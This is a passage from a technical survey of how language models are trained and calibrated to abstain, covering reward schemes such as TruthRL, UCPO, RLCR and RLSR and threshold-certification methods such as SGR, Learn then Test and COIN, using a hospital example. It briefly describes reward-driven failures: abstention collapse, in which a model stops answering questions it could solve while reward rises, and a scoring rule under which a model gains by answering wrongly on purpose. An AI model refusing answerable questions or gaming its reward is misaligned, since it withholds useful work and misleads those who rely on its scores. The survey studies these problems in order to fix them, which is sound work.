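Comparing with the average is less of a flaw than this suggests. By the paper's algebra, an update makes abstaining less likely exactly when the share of answered attempts that are correct exceeds the reward for abstaining. This is Chow's rule applied to one question, so each update pushes the model the right way on the question it came from. The damage must come from how these updates change the model's behavior on other questions.

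*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and a right answer scores 1 while a wrong answer scores −4. Answering everything averages 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 per question, while refusing everything scores 0. If the decision to answer depends on an internal signal that all questions share, penalties on the hard questions also make the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

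The model then has trouble recovering. If *a* is the probability that it answers, every update to its decision whether to answer includes the factor *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *a* is 0.01, so the model barely learns once it has nearly stopped answering. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues proved that the penalty's pull on the answer rate includes the same factor, so it fades too. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from −1 towards 0, so the training appears to be going well.

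In their tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took at most ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. The proof covers simplified models of the decision to answer, and ordinary language models don't meet its conditions. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained with TruthRL also settled at coverages between 19% and 92%, well above zero. The theory therefore explains how an answer rate can collapse, but it doesn't fully explain why the TruthRL models settled at those coverages.

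The two papers propose different remedies. Zeng and colleagues keep abstention as something the model does, but change how training credits it. Their method, UCPO, compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An abstention gets a fraction of the credit that a right answer gets:

fraction = [*w*/(*u* + *w*)] × (1 − *u*) − [*g*/(*g* + *w*)] × *u*

Here *g*, *w* and *u* are the shares of attempts that are right, wrong and abstentions. The fraction is large when errors are common and falls as abstentions increase. For Llama on maths problems, UCPO held abstentions to 39% of the test questions and raised selective accuracy from 19% to 28%. But the easy question, with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, gives a fraction of 0.33. The formula therefore makes abstaining more likely on a question the model usually gets right. Che and colleagues would instead have the model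 answer every question and report its confidence, with a threshold applied only after training.

### Better answers or better withholding

At the same coverage, a trained model can have lower risk than a filtered one because it produces fewer wrong answers or because it is better at identifying and withholding them. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to measure these two effects separately.

Start with the questions that the original model gets wrong. Training may correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, and the difference between these numbers is the net number of corrections. Abstaining removes an error whenever the system withholds a question that the original model got wrong. So:

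errors left = original errors − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Dividing by the number of answers given turns this into selective risk. With *N* questions, coverage *c* and an original error rate of *r*₀:

selective risk = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × *D*

*A*, which Zhang and colleagues call answering ability, is the net number of corrections divided by the number of answers given. *D*, which they call distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. If two systems start from the same model and have the same coverage, any difference in their risk must come from *A* or *D*.

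Suppose the hospital's model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 of its answers. If 24 of those 30 were wrong, 16 errors remain among the other 70, for a risk of 22.9%. If training also corrects a net five of the 70 remaining answers and the system withholds the same 30, the risk falls to 11/70, or 15.7%, although the system is no better at choosing what to withhold. Without those corrections, 29 of the 30 withheld answers would have to be wrong to leave only 11 errors.

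Zhang and colleagues applied this split to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They trained each model with TruthRL on each dataset. They also put filters on the original models, with thresholds set to match the coverage of the trained models. The table shows averages over the nine model-dataset pairs.

| System | Answering ability (*A*) | Distinguishing ability (*D*) |
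|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |
| Original model, average token probability | 0 | 59.5% |
| Original model, self-check | 0 | 74.8% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 0 | 84.6% |

TruthRL looks much better at recognising wrong answers than a filter based on average token probability, but no better than one based on semantic entropy. Its average risk was still lower, at 26.9% against 31.3%, and according to the split, this is because its answers were better.

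The measure of withholding is limited because it relies on the original model's answers. If training taught the model the right answer to a question it used to get wrong, and the model abstained anyway, that abstention still counts as good withholding. The percentages also depend on how hard the questions are. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA imply that the original model got about 80% of the questions wrong, so withholding at random would score about 80%. TruthRL scored 91.8% there, only about 12 percentage points higher.

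If the advantage comes from better answers, developers could train for accuracy alone and then filter the trained model's answers. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). During training, a right answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1. They then fit a probe to the trained model, and the hospital can move the threshold as it likes. The next table gives average risk over the nine pairs, with all the systems in a row compared at the same coverage. The TruthRL row uses an abstention reward of 0.

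| Abstention method | Its own risk | Original model with entropy filter | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Models trained with R-Tuning or UCPO did worse than the original model with a filter and no training. TruthRL did much better, but TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across TruthRL's three reward settings, by 1.5 percentage points on average.

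That average depends heavily on one model. On Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, TAPS had lower risk than TruthRL in all nine comparisons, by about 5 points on average. On the other two models, it had lower risk in 8 of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. The comparisons also overlap, because the three reward settings gave similar coverages. For those two models, TAPS is about as good as TruthRL and leaves the threshold adjustable, but the results don't show that it is more accurate at a given coverage.

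TruthRL may also provide a benefit that TAPS does not. Zhang and colleagues put a probe on the answers of a Qwen3-8B model trained with TruthRL. At low coverage, this combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS on Natural Questions and PopQA. On TriviaQA, the two risk-coverage curves were nearly the same.

TruthRL's lower risk is useful to a hospital whatever its source, but it is poor evidence of self-knowledge. A filter on the untrained model found wrong answers about equally well, so the lower risk mainly shows that the model learned to answer more questions correctly.

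### Training a model to rank its answers

The other approach keeps an answer and a confidence score for every question. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

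reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at that confidence, but only −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

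Not every penalty for bad confidence has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model earns 0 for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with zero confidence. It earns at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right, so it would score higher by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA in which two-thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer them. After training for accuracy alone, the model was right on 63.0% of questions, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1%, AUROC rose to 0.69, and expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

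*Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* introduces SelectLLM, which builds selective prediction into fine-tuning by optimising the model's performance on the questions it answers. The paper reports that this improves abstention while keeping accuracy high on trivia, common-sense questions and medical concepts.

RLCR rewards calibration, which a risk-coverage curve doesn't measure. The method in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, called RLSR, rewards ranking directly. Each training step works as follows:

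1. Take a batch of questions and have the model answer each one several times, stating its confidence each time. The main experiments used 48 questions with 32 answers each.
2. Pool all *n* answers, here 1,536, and rank them from the lowest confidence to the highest.
3. Give the answer at rank *k* a weight of 1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1).
4. Reward a right answer with its weight, and penalise a wrong one by the same amount.
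5. Subtract the average reward for each question, and make answers with a positive result more likely.

The weight is *n* times the amount an error at that position adds to AURC, so confident errors get the largest weights. Suppose a batch has two questions with two answers each.

| Question | Outcome | Confidence | Weight | Reward | Reward minus question average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 2.08 | +2.08 | +1.33 |
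| 1 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.58 | −0.58 | −1.33 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.8 | 1.08 | −1.08 | −0.42 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.42 |

Both answers to the second question are wrong, so the model would learn nothing from them if it were trained for accuracy. RLSR makes the less confident one more likely, which teaches the model to be unsure about such questions. The rewards for right answers also matter, because AURC counts only errors. A reward copied directly from it would be zero for a right answer, whether the model stated a confidence of 0.3 or 0.9.

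The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on either the modified HotpotQA or BigMath, a set of maths problems, and used each model's stated confidence as the score. They tested each model on the kind of questions it had trained on (in domain) and on other kinds (out of domain).

| Training | AURC, in domain | ECE, in domain | AURC, out of domain | ECE, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
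| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| **BigMath** | | | | |
| None | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy only | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RLSR | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

RLSR had the lowest AURC in all four tests. On HotpotQA, RLCR was far better calibrated than RLSR, with an ECE of 0.05 against 0.24, but its AURC was worse, at 0.51 against 0.44. To see why, the researchers looked at the questions that the three trained models all got right or all got wrong, which removes differences in accuracy. RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 on right answers and 0.39 on wrong ones. Both averages are close to its actual accuracy, but they barely separate right answers from wrong ones. RLSR averaged 0.89 and 0.52, and the model trained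 only for accuracy averaged 1.00 and 0.98.

This is better evidence of self-knowledge than TruthRL's lower risk, because the grades are the same and only the confidence differs. But the practical improvement is modest. Even when RLSR answered only the tenth of HotpotQA questions it was most confident about, it was right on just 66% of them.

The advantage also varied with the test and training settings. When the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds and some randomness in the answers, the in-domain gap between RLSR and RLCR shrank from 0.07 to 0.03 but stayed larger than the variation between seeds. Cutting the batch from 48 questions to 32 raised RLSR's out-of-domain AURC from 0.41 to 0.47, the same as accuracy training. The increase was all in maths, where AURC went from 0.30 to 0.49. The researchers suspect that the extra training steps made the model forget some of its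 maths, but they didn't test whether smaller batches also hurt the other methods.

### Does accuracy training help or hurt the curve?

The two papers' results on training for accuracy alone seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* reports that out-of-domain AURC rose from 0.44 to 0.47 after such training on HotpotQA, and from 0.49 to 0.53 after such training on BigMath.

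Differences in the test questions explain part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues always tested a model on the dataset it had trained on. The other paper's in-domain results agree with theirs, since accuracy training lowered AURC from 0.60 to 0.56 on HotpotQA and from 0.41 to 0.28 on maths. That paper used the same confidence score in and out of domain, so the score can't explain why the effect reversed out of domain.

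The results from Damani and colleagues, who used the same original model and the same modified HotpotQA, suggest a reason.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In domain | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Out of domain | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Accuracy training made the stated confidence slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, both in and out of domain. The risk-coverage curve still improved in domain because accuracy rose a lot, but it got worse out of domain, where accuracy barely rose. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in domain. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, and AURC often improved even when AUROC got worse. For a hospital, this means a better curve on questions like those in the training set may come entirely from more accurate answers, and may not carry over to new kinds of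 questions.

The choice of confidence score matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues used average token probability, a self-check, semantic entropy and a probe, but not the model's stated confidence, which was the main score in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. An appendix to that paper tests other scores on models trained on HotpotQA. The table gives each model's AURC with each score. The accuracy-trained model is the same in every row, while the researchers retrained RLSR for each score.

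| Score | Accuracy only, in domain | RLSR, in domain | Accuracy only, out of domain | RLSR, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Average token probability | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Agreement across eight samples | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Switching the accuracy-trained model from stated confidence to agreement lowered its AURC from 0.56 to 0.37 in domain and from 0.47 to 0.38 out of domain. Both results are better than RLSR's with stated confidence. When both models used agreement, RLSR's advantage shrank from 0.12 to 0.02 in domain and from 0.06 to 0.01 out of domain. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with TruthRL, whose apparent ability to withhold wrong answers disappeared when they compared it with a strong filter.

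The appendix doesn't report the original model's AURC with agreement as the score, so it doesn't show whether accuracy training helps or hurts out of domain with a strong score. It shows only that the accuracy-trained model's curve is much better when its answers are ranked by agreement than by its stated confidence.

Other scores need the same care. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the accuracy-trained model's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, while its stated confidence was at chance. They averaged over only the final answer's tokens, whereas the RLSR researchers averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning. This may be why token probability did little better than stated confidence in the RLSR test. Probes have also given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues got good results by refitting one after accuracy training, but the linear probe that Damani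 and colleagues fitted reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA. A hospital would have to test several scores on its own model before deciding that the model needs special training.

After accuracy training, agreement among the model's repeated answers already carried a good deal of information about which ones were wrong, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it. RLSR made stated confidence much more informative, which is useful to the hospital because it requires only one response, while measuring agreement takes eight. But most of RLSR's advantage disappears when both models use agreement, so the training seems mainly to have improved how the model reports its uncertainty. There is much less evidence that it gave the model new information about its own mistakes.

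## Choosing a threshold that keeps errors below a target

Whichever confidence score the hospital uses, it has to pick a threshold. Suppose it wants no more than 5% of the answers its staff see to be wrong. If it uses the threshold at the highest coverage where the plotted risk-coverage curve is at or below 5%, the true error rate may still be well above 5%.

### Why the plotted curve is not a guarantee

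Each point on the curve is an estimate. Suppose the true error rate above some threshold is 8%. If 100 test answers are above that threshold, there is an 18% chance that five or fewer are wrong, in which case the measured risk is 5% or less.

Searching the curve makes this worse, because a point picked for its low measured error is more likely to be low by chance. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so their measured errors tend to be too low or too high together, but each extra threshold still adds a chance of being misled.

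A small safety margin doesn't always keep errors below the target. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examined a rule that some of them had published earlier. It adds one imaginary error to the count at each threshold, then picks the loosest threshold that still meets the target. They constructed a population with four bands of confidence and calculated exactly how the rule performs with 25 calibration questions. With a target of 20%, the accepted answers had an average error rate of 20.8%, slightly above the limit the rule was supposed to guarantee.

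Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain why the usual proofs don't cover such rules. Many of these proofs require the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold rises, but here it can move in either direction, as Model A's selective risk did.

### Separate questions for each step

To get a threshold it can defend, the hospital should divide its graded questions into three sets, none of which it used for fine-tuning:

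1. Use the first set to choose the confidence score and its prompt, and to fit any probe or regression.
2. Use the second, the calibration set, to choose the threshold.
3. Use the third to test the finished system once.

A probe usually ranks the answers it was fitted on better than new ones, so choosing a threshold on the first set would make the error rate look lower than it would be on new answers. Testing on the third set can reveal mistakes that no formula accounts for, such as calibration questions that were also in the training data. If the hospital changes the threshold after seeing the test result, it has used the test set for calibration and needs new questions for the final test.

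### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv call their algorithm Selection with Guaranteed Risk, or SGR. The user gives it a target risk and a failure allowance *δ*, which is the accepted probability that the guarantee turns out to be false. With 1,000 calibration questions, a target of 5% and a *δ* of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the 1,000 answers by confidence.
2. Set the threshold so that it accepts the top 500, and count the errors among them.
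3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. If the bound is below 5%, lower the threshold to accept about 750 answers. If it isn't, raise the threshold to accept about 250.
5. Keep halving the remaining range in this way, for ten steps in total. Ten are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.
6. Return the last threshold and its bound.

The upper bound comes from the binomial distribution. If *e* of *m* accepted answers are wrong, the bound *b* is the solution of

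Σ (*m* choose *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = *δ*′, summed from *j* = 0 to *e*

The left side is the chance of seeing *e* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *b*. So *b* is the highest error rate at which that chance is still at least *δ*′. Statisticians call *b* the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound.

For one threshold fixed in advance, *δ*′ is the whole allowance of 5%. SGR tries ten thresholds and any of the ten bounds could be wrong, so it gives each step a tenth of the allowance, or 0.5%. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ᵐ = *δ*′, and the number of answers needed to certify a 5% risk is

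*m* = ln *δ*′ / ln 0.95

This gives 58.4 for an allowance of 5% and 103.3 for 0.5%, so the hospital needs 59 and 104 error-free answers respectively. It needs more answers if some are wrong.

| Errors among the accepted answers | Answers needed, one threshold fixed in advance | Answers needed, ten search steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 104 |
| 1 | 93 | 146 |
| 2 | 124 | 182 |
| 3 | 153 | 216 |

Three errors in 216 answers is an observed risk of only 1.4%, so with a few hundred answers the curve has to be far below the target. These counts include only accepted answers, so a system that answers 3% of questions would need nearly 2,000 calibration questions to produce 59 answers.

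The last threshold SGR tries may have failed, so the hospital should check the returned bound and can instead use the loosest threshold that passed. The published proof also treats the threshold at each step as fixed beforehand, but after the first step, each threshold depends on the errors counted so far. Choosing ten thresholds in advance, using the first set of questions, avoids this problem and needs the same division by ten.

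Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classifiers with a *δ* of only 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. With a target of 1%, the chosen threshold had an observed risk of 0.79% on the calibration images and a bound of 0.99%. At that threshold, the classifier answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The test error was below the bound in all 38 combinations of dataset, network and target they tried. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies SGR to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

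### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

When there are many thresholds, dividing the allowance leaves little for each, which makes it harder to show that any one meets the target. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) runs a statistical test on each candidate threshold to determine whether the data rule out a true risk above the target. The simplest correction for running many tests divides *δ* by the number of candidates, as above.

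They also describe a method that doesn't divide the 5% allowance among the candidates. The hospital fixes the order of the candidates before seeing the calibration results, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest. It tests each one with the full 5% allowance, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. Because testing stops at the first failure, the hospital can certify a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

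The hospital has to stop at the first failure. If it kept going and took any later threshold that passed, every bad threshold would have its own chance of passing. With a 5% target, a threshold that accepts fewer than 59 answers fails even if all of them are right, so the hospital should start with one that accepts well over 59.

### A threshold test on medical questions

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* shows what can happen without an upper bound. The researchers tested their HotpotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models got between 57% and 59% right when they answered every question. The researchers set a target of 75% accuracy, or 25% risk. For each model, they found the lowest threshold that met the target on 1,272 validation questions, then applied it to 1,273 test questions.

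The model trained with RLCR, which rewards calibration, fell from 81.0% accuracy on the validation questions to 72.2% on the test questions, below the target. The model trained with RLSR, which rewards ranking, scored 78.9% on both. The RLCR model answered only 1.4% of the test questions and the RLSR model only 3.0%, though the paper describes RLSR as the only method that met the target with reasonable coverage.

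The paper gives only percentages, but just one set of counts fits them. The table adds the Wilson interval, introduced earlier, and the exact upper bound for a single threshold with a 5% allowance.

| Model and questions | Right answers | Observed risk | 95% interval for risk | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, validation | 17 of 21 | 19% | 8% to 40% | 38% |
| RLCR, test | 13 of 18 | 28% | 12% to 51% | 50% |
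| RLSR, validation | 30 of 38 | 21% | 11% to 36% | 35% |
| RLSR, test | 30 of 38 | 21% | 11% to 36% | 35% |

The 25% target is inside all four intervals and below all four upper bounds, so the results don't certify that either model meets it. The validation bounds are also too low, because they don't account for the search for a threshold. With 38 answers, RLSR could have made at most four errors and still been certified at 25% risk, but it made eight. If its observed risk stayed at 21%, certification would take roughly 350 answers, or about 12,000 test questions at 3% coverage.

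The test doesn't show that RLCR's threshold failed, either. One more right answer would have met the target, with 14 of 18, or 77.8%. Two more errors would have put RLSR below the target. RLSR's identical scores on the two sets are weak evidence of stability, because with so few answers they are partly a coincidence.

A method with a guarantee would have returned no threshold for RLSR. RLSR's threshold was already 1.0, the highest possible confidence, and every lower threshold had a validation accuracy below 75%. This result would have been useful to a hospital because it would show that the target can't be guaranteed with this combination of model, score and data.

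The model trained only for accuracy never reached 75% on the validation questions. Even with the threshold at 1.0, it was right on only 66.6% of the questions it answered. The researchers tried to repair its confidence with temperature scaling, which turns a stated confidence *s* into

1 / (1 + ((1 − *s*)/*s*)^(1/*T*))

The best-fitting *T* was about 47.9, a sign of severe overconfidence. It turns a confidence of 0.80 into 0.507 and one of 0.90 into 0.511. Every confidence of 1.0 became 0.62, which was still the highest score, and those answers were still 66.6% accurate. This formula never changes the order of the answers, so the hospital would have had the same operating points.

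### Guarantees designed for language models

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, bound the error rate among accepted answers with the same exact formula as SGR. They also try Hoeffding's bound, which is easier to compute:

upper bound = observed risk + √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*m*))

This bound is much looser than the exact bound when errors are rare. Certifying a 5% risk takes 600 error-free answers with this bound and 59 with the exact one.

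COIN gives every threshold the full allowance, on the grounds that risk usually rises as the system accepts less certain answers. Its formal definition accepts a threshold only if all stricter ones also pass, a condition like the stopping rule in *Learn then Test*. Taken literally, this would never return a threshold, because the strictest one accepts a single answer, and even if that answer is right, the upper bound on risk is 95%. The paper's practical instructions drop the condition and take the loosest threshold that passes. Without the condition, the chosen threshold isn't guaranteed to meet the target, even if risk does rise steadily.

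One of COIN's results suggests that the thresholds may be too loose. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, with an error target of 25%, the version with Hoeffding's bound kept 92% of the right answers and the version with the exact bound kept 79%. But the exact bound is never higher on the same data, so it should never accept fewer answers. The scoring probably explains this. COIN averaged results over 100 random splits of the data and counted a split as zero if its test error exceeded the target. If both versions used the same splits, the exact version must have missed the target on the test half in at least 13 of them. Some of these misses could be due to chance in the test half, so this doesn't disprove the guarantee, which concerns the true error rate.

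Confidence-interval calibration (CIC) is a similar method. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove that it works if the hospital chooses a list of thresholds in advance and divides *δ* among them. With 20 thresholds, certifying a 5% risk would take 117 answers with no errors. Their experiments instead use the full *δ* at every threshold. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but the published algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

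The experiments show how much the choice of bound matters. With a 5% target on CommonsenseQA, the exact bound found a threshold for Qwen2.5-7B in all 100 splits, and the system answered 57% of the questions. Hoeffding's bound found one in only 11 splits. For Vicuna-13B, the exact bound found a threshold in 14 splits, and the average test error in those was 5.5%, above the target. A split with no threshold counts as a success under the guarantee, so the guarantee can hold across all 100 splits even if the few thresholds found often give errors above the target. Dong and Shinnou report the average error and its spread, but not how many splits missed the target, which is the number needed to check a high-probability guarantee.

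*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) instead has the model produce several answers to each question, and bounds the chance that none of them is acceptable. The first stage uses the exact bound to find how many samples the model needs. This search can use the full allowance, because drawing more samples can never remove an acceptable answer. If even the maximum number of samples can't meet the target, the method abstains. The second stage removes doubtful answers from the set, while limiting how often it removes all the acceptable ones.

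With a 5% limit on each stage, the combined limit is 9.75%, and Llama 3.1-8B missed on 8.4% of trivia questions. A doctor at the hospital would get a list that usually contains an acceptable answer, possibly among several wrong ones. The combined limit doesn't apply to the error rate of single answers shown to staff.

SAFER's two stages also give different guarantees. The first holds with high probability and the second only on average. Suppose 100 hospitals each calibrate a threshold for a 5% target, and all answer the same number of questions. If 50 of them have a true risk of 2% and 50 have 8%, the target holds on average, but half the hospitals are above it. With a high-probability guarantee and a *δ* of 5%, at most about five hospitals would be above the target. The high-probability guarantee is more useful to a hospital, which calibrates one threshold and keeps using it. SAFER's paper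 states its combined limit as a high-probability guarantee, but the second stage's on-average guarantee is too weak to support that.

Wang, Ye and colleagues replaced their faulty rule with SC-LEC, a method whose guarantee holds on average. It starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and limits how many more answers the search can accept. With a 20% error target on CommonsenseQA, its better version raised Qwen2.5-32B's coverage from 67% to 78%, with an error rate of about 8%. On TriviaQA, it added less than two points of coverage for any model. Although versions of *Learn then Test* give a stronger, high-probability guarantee, they answered more questions than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons.

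Lin and Dong's method requires every stricter threshold to meet the target too, so it won't choose one that passes by luck while stricter ones fail. With a 15% target on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, it answered 58.7% of the questions with an average error of 13.8%. Its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, so it doesn't ensure that the target is met with 500 or 1,000 calibration questions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a finite-sample result for choosing the loosest passing threshold, but it allows the error to exceed the target by an amount that depends on how much the chosen threshold can shift when the data change slightly.

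| Method | What it bounds | Type of guarantee | How it allows for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR | error rate among accepted answers | high probability | divides *δ* among the search steps |
| *Learn then Test* | error rate among accepted answers, or another chosen risk | high probability | divides *δ*, or tests in a fixed order and stops at a failure |
| COIN | error rate among accepted answers | high probability | relies on risk rising as the threshold loosens |
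| CIC | error rate among accepted answers | high probability | divides *δ* in the theorem, but not in the experiments |
| SC-LEC | error rate among accepted answers | on average, from a starting point certified with high probability | limits how far the search can go |
| Lin and Dong's method | error rate among accepted answers | only in the limit of large samples | requires all stricter thresholds to pass |
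| SAFER | chance that a set has no acceptable answer | high probability for the first stage, on average for the second | needs no correction for the number of samples |

For the hospital, the exact bound with a short list of preset thresholds is the easiest of these to defend, because it needs no assumption about the shape of the curve and anyone with the counts can check the arithmetic.

### What the guarantees assume

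All these methods assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions, usually that both are independent draws from the same population. Some of the papers use a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and future questions together wouldn't change their joint probability. A hospital that calibrates on exam questions and then takes questions about real patients has no guarantee that errors will stay below the target, however large its calibration set. The bound also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted questions, so it can hold even when one group of patients gets far more errors than another.

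The guarantee also depends on how answers are graded. For open-ended questions, CIC's experiments count an answer as right if its measured similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.6, while COIN's main experiments require more than 0.7, so an answer with a similarity of 0.65 would be right in CIC and wrong in COIN. A hospital that certifies a 5% risk with a lenient grader has certified only that the grader will reject at most about 5% of answers.

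Finally, the bound applies to one fixed system. After further fine-tuning, the old threshold can let more errors through, as in the earlier sharpening example. A new prompt, a new chat template or an update by the model's supplier can have the same effect. After any of these changes, the hospital has to run the calibration questions through the new system, grade the answers and choose the threshold again.

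The hospital can reuse the same questions if it hasn't trained on them or used their results to decide what to train on. But each new calibration adds another chance of a false guarantee. If the hospital fine-tunes five versions and allows a 5% failure probability for each, the chance that at least one guarantee is false could be as high as 25%. To keep the total at 5%, it can allow 1% for each version. Certifying a risk of 5% at a single preset threshold then takes 90 error-free answers instead of 59.

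## Testing the curve on new domains and on separate groups

A threshold that meets its target at one hospital may miss it at another, because the guarantees behind it assume a similar mix of questions. Even at the original hospital, a low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of patients. The original risk-coverage curve shows neither problem, so the hospital has to test for them separately.

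### What new inputs do to a fixed threshold

In an earlier example, the hospital's system answered 600 of 1,000 questions and got 60 of those wrong. If another hospital installs the same system and keeps the threshold, its results could differ in three ways.

| | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 600 | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| Coverage falls | 450 | 45 | 45% | 10% |
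| Risk rises | 600 | 120 | 60% | 20% |
| Both | 450 | 90 | 45% | 20% |

The new hospital will notice a fall in coverage without grading any answers, because more questions will reach its doctors, but it will notice a rise in risk only if someone grades the answers that pass the threshold. If only the risk rises, the doctors get as many questions as before while staff see twice as many wrong answers.

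*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames of each video and then with six. The same confidence threshold kept risk almost constant, at 9.4% and then 9.3%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Ortiz counts this as a failure because the model's average confidence fell by only 3% when it lost two-thirds of the frames. But without a threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the missing frames seldom changed whether an answer was right, and there was little reason for confidence to fall further.

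A new prompt can do more damage. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold to limit Qwen3-4B's error rate on science questions to 10%. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, coverage fell from 86.9% to 67.4% and risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold cut risk to 6.7% but also cut coverage to 36.0%, so the curve itself had got worse. Rewording the prompt in a formal style had almost no effect.

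An average calibration check can miss a decline in how well a model's confidence ranks its answers. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tests models that choose from a list of options using images and text. For one of them, Jev 1.14, showing the options as an image instead of text raised the risk at 50% coverage from 3.2% to 8.8%. The ranking became much worse, but average confidence fell about as much as accuracy, so the gap between them stayed nearly the same.

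### Mixing familiar and new questions

Users often ask a model a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran the founding experiment on this problem in language processing, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to answer SQuAD questions by finding the answer in the accompanying passage. They then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which included news questions and trivia.

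"Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift" compared the model's own probability with a trained selector, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. The selector uses the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training data included SQuAD questions and 2,000 questions from an outside dataset, and the test always used a different outside dataset. The table averages the results over all 20 pairings of outside training and test datasets.

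| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Own probability, with the outside questions added to fine-tuning | 51.8% | 22.8% |
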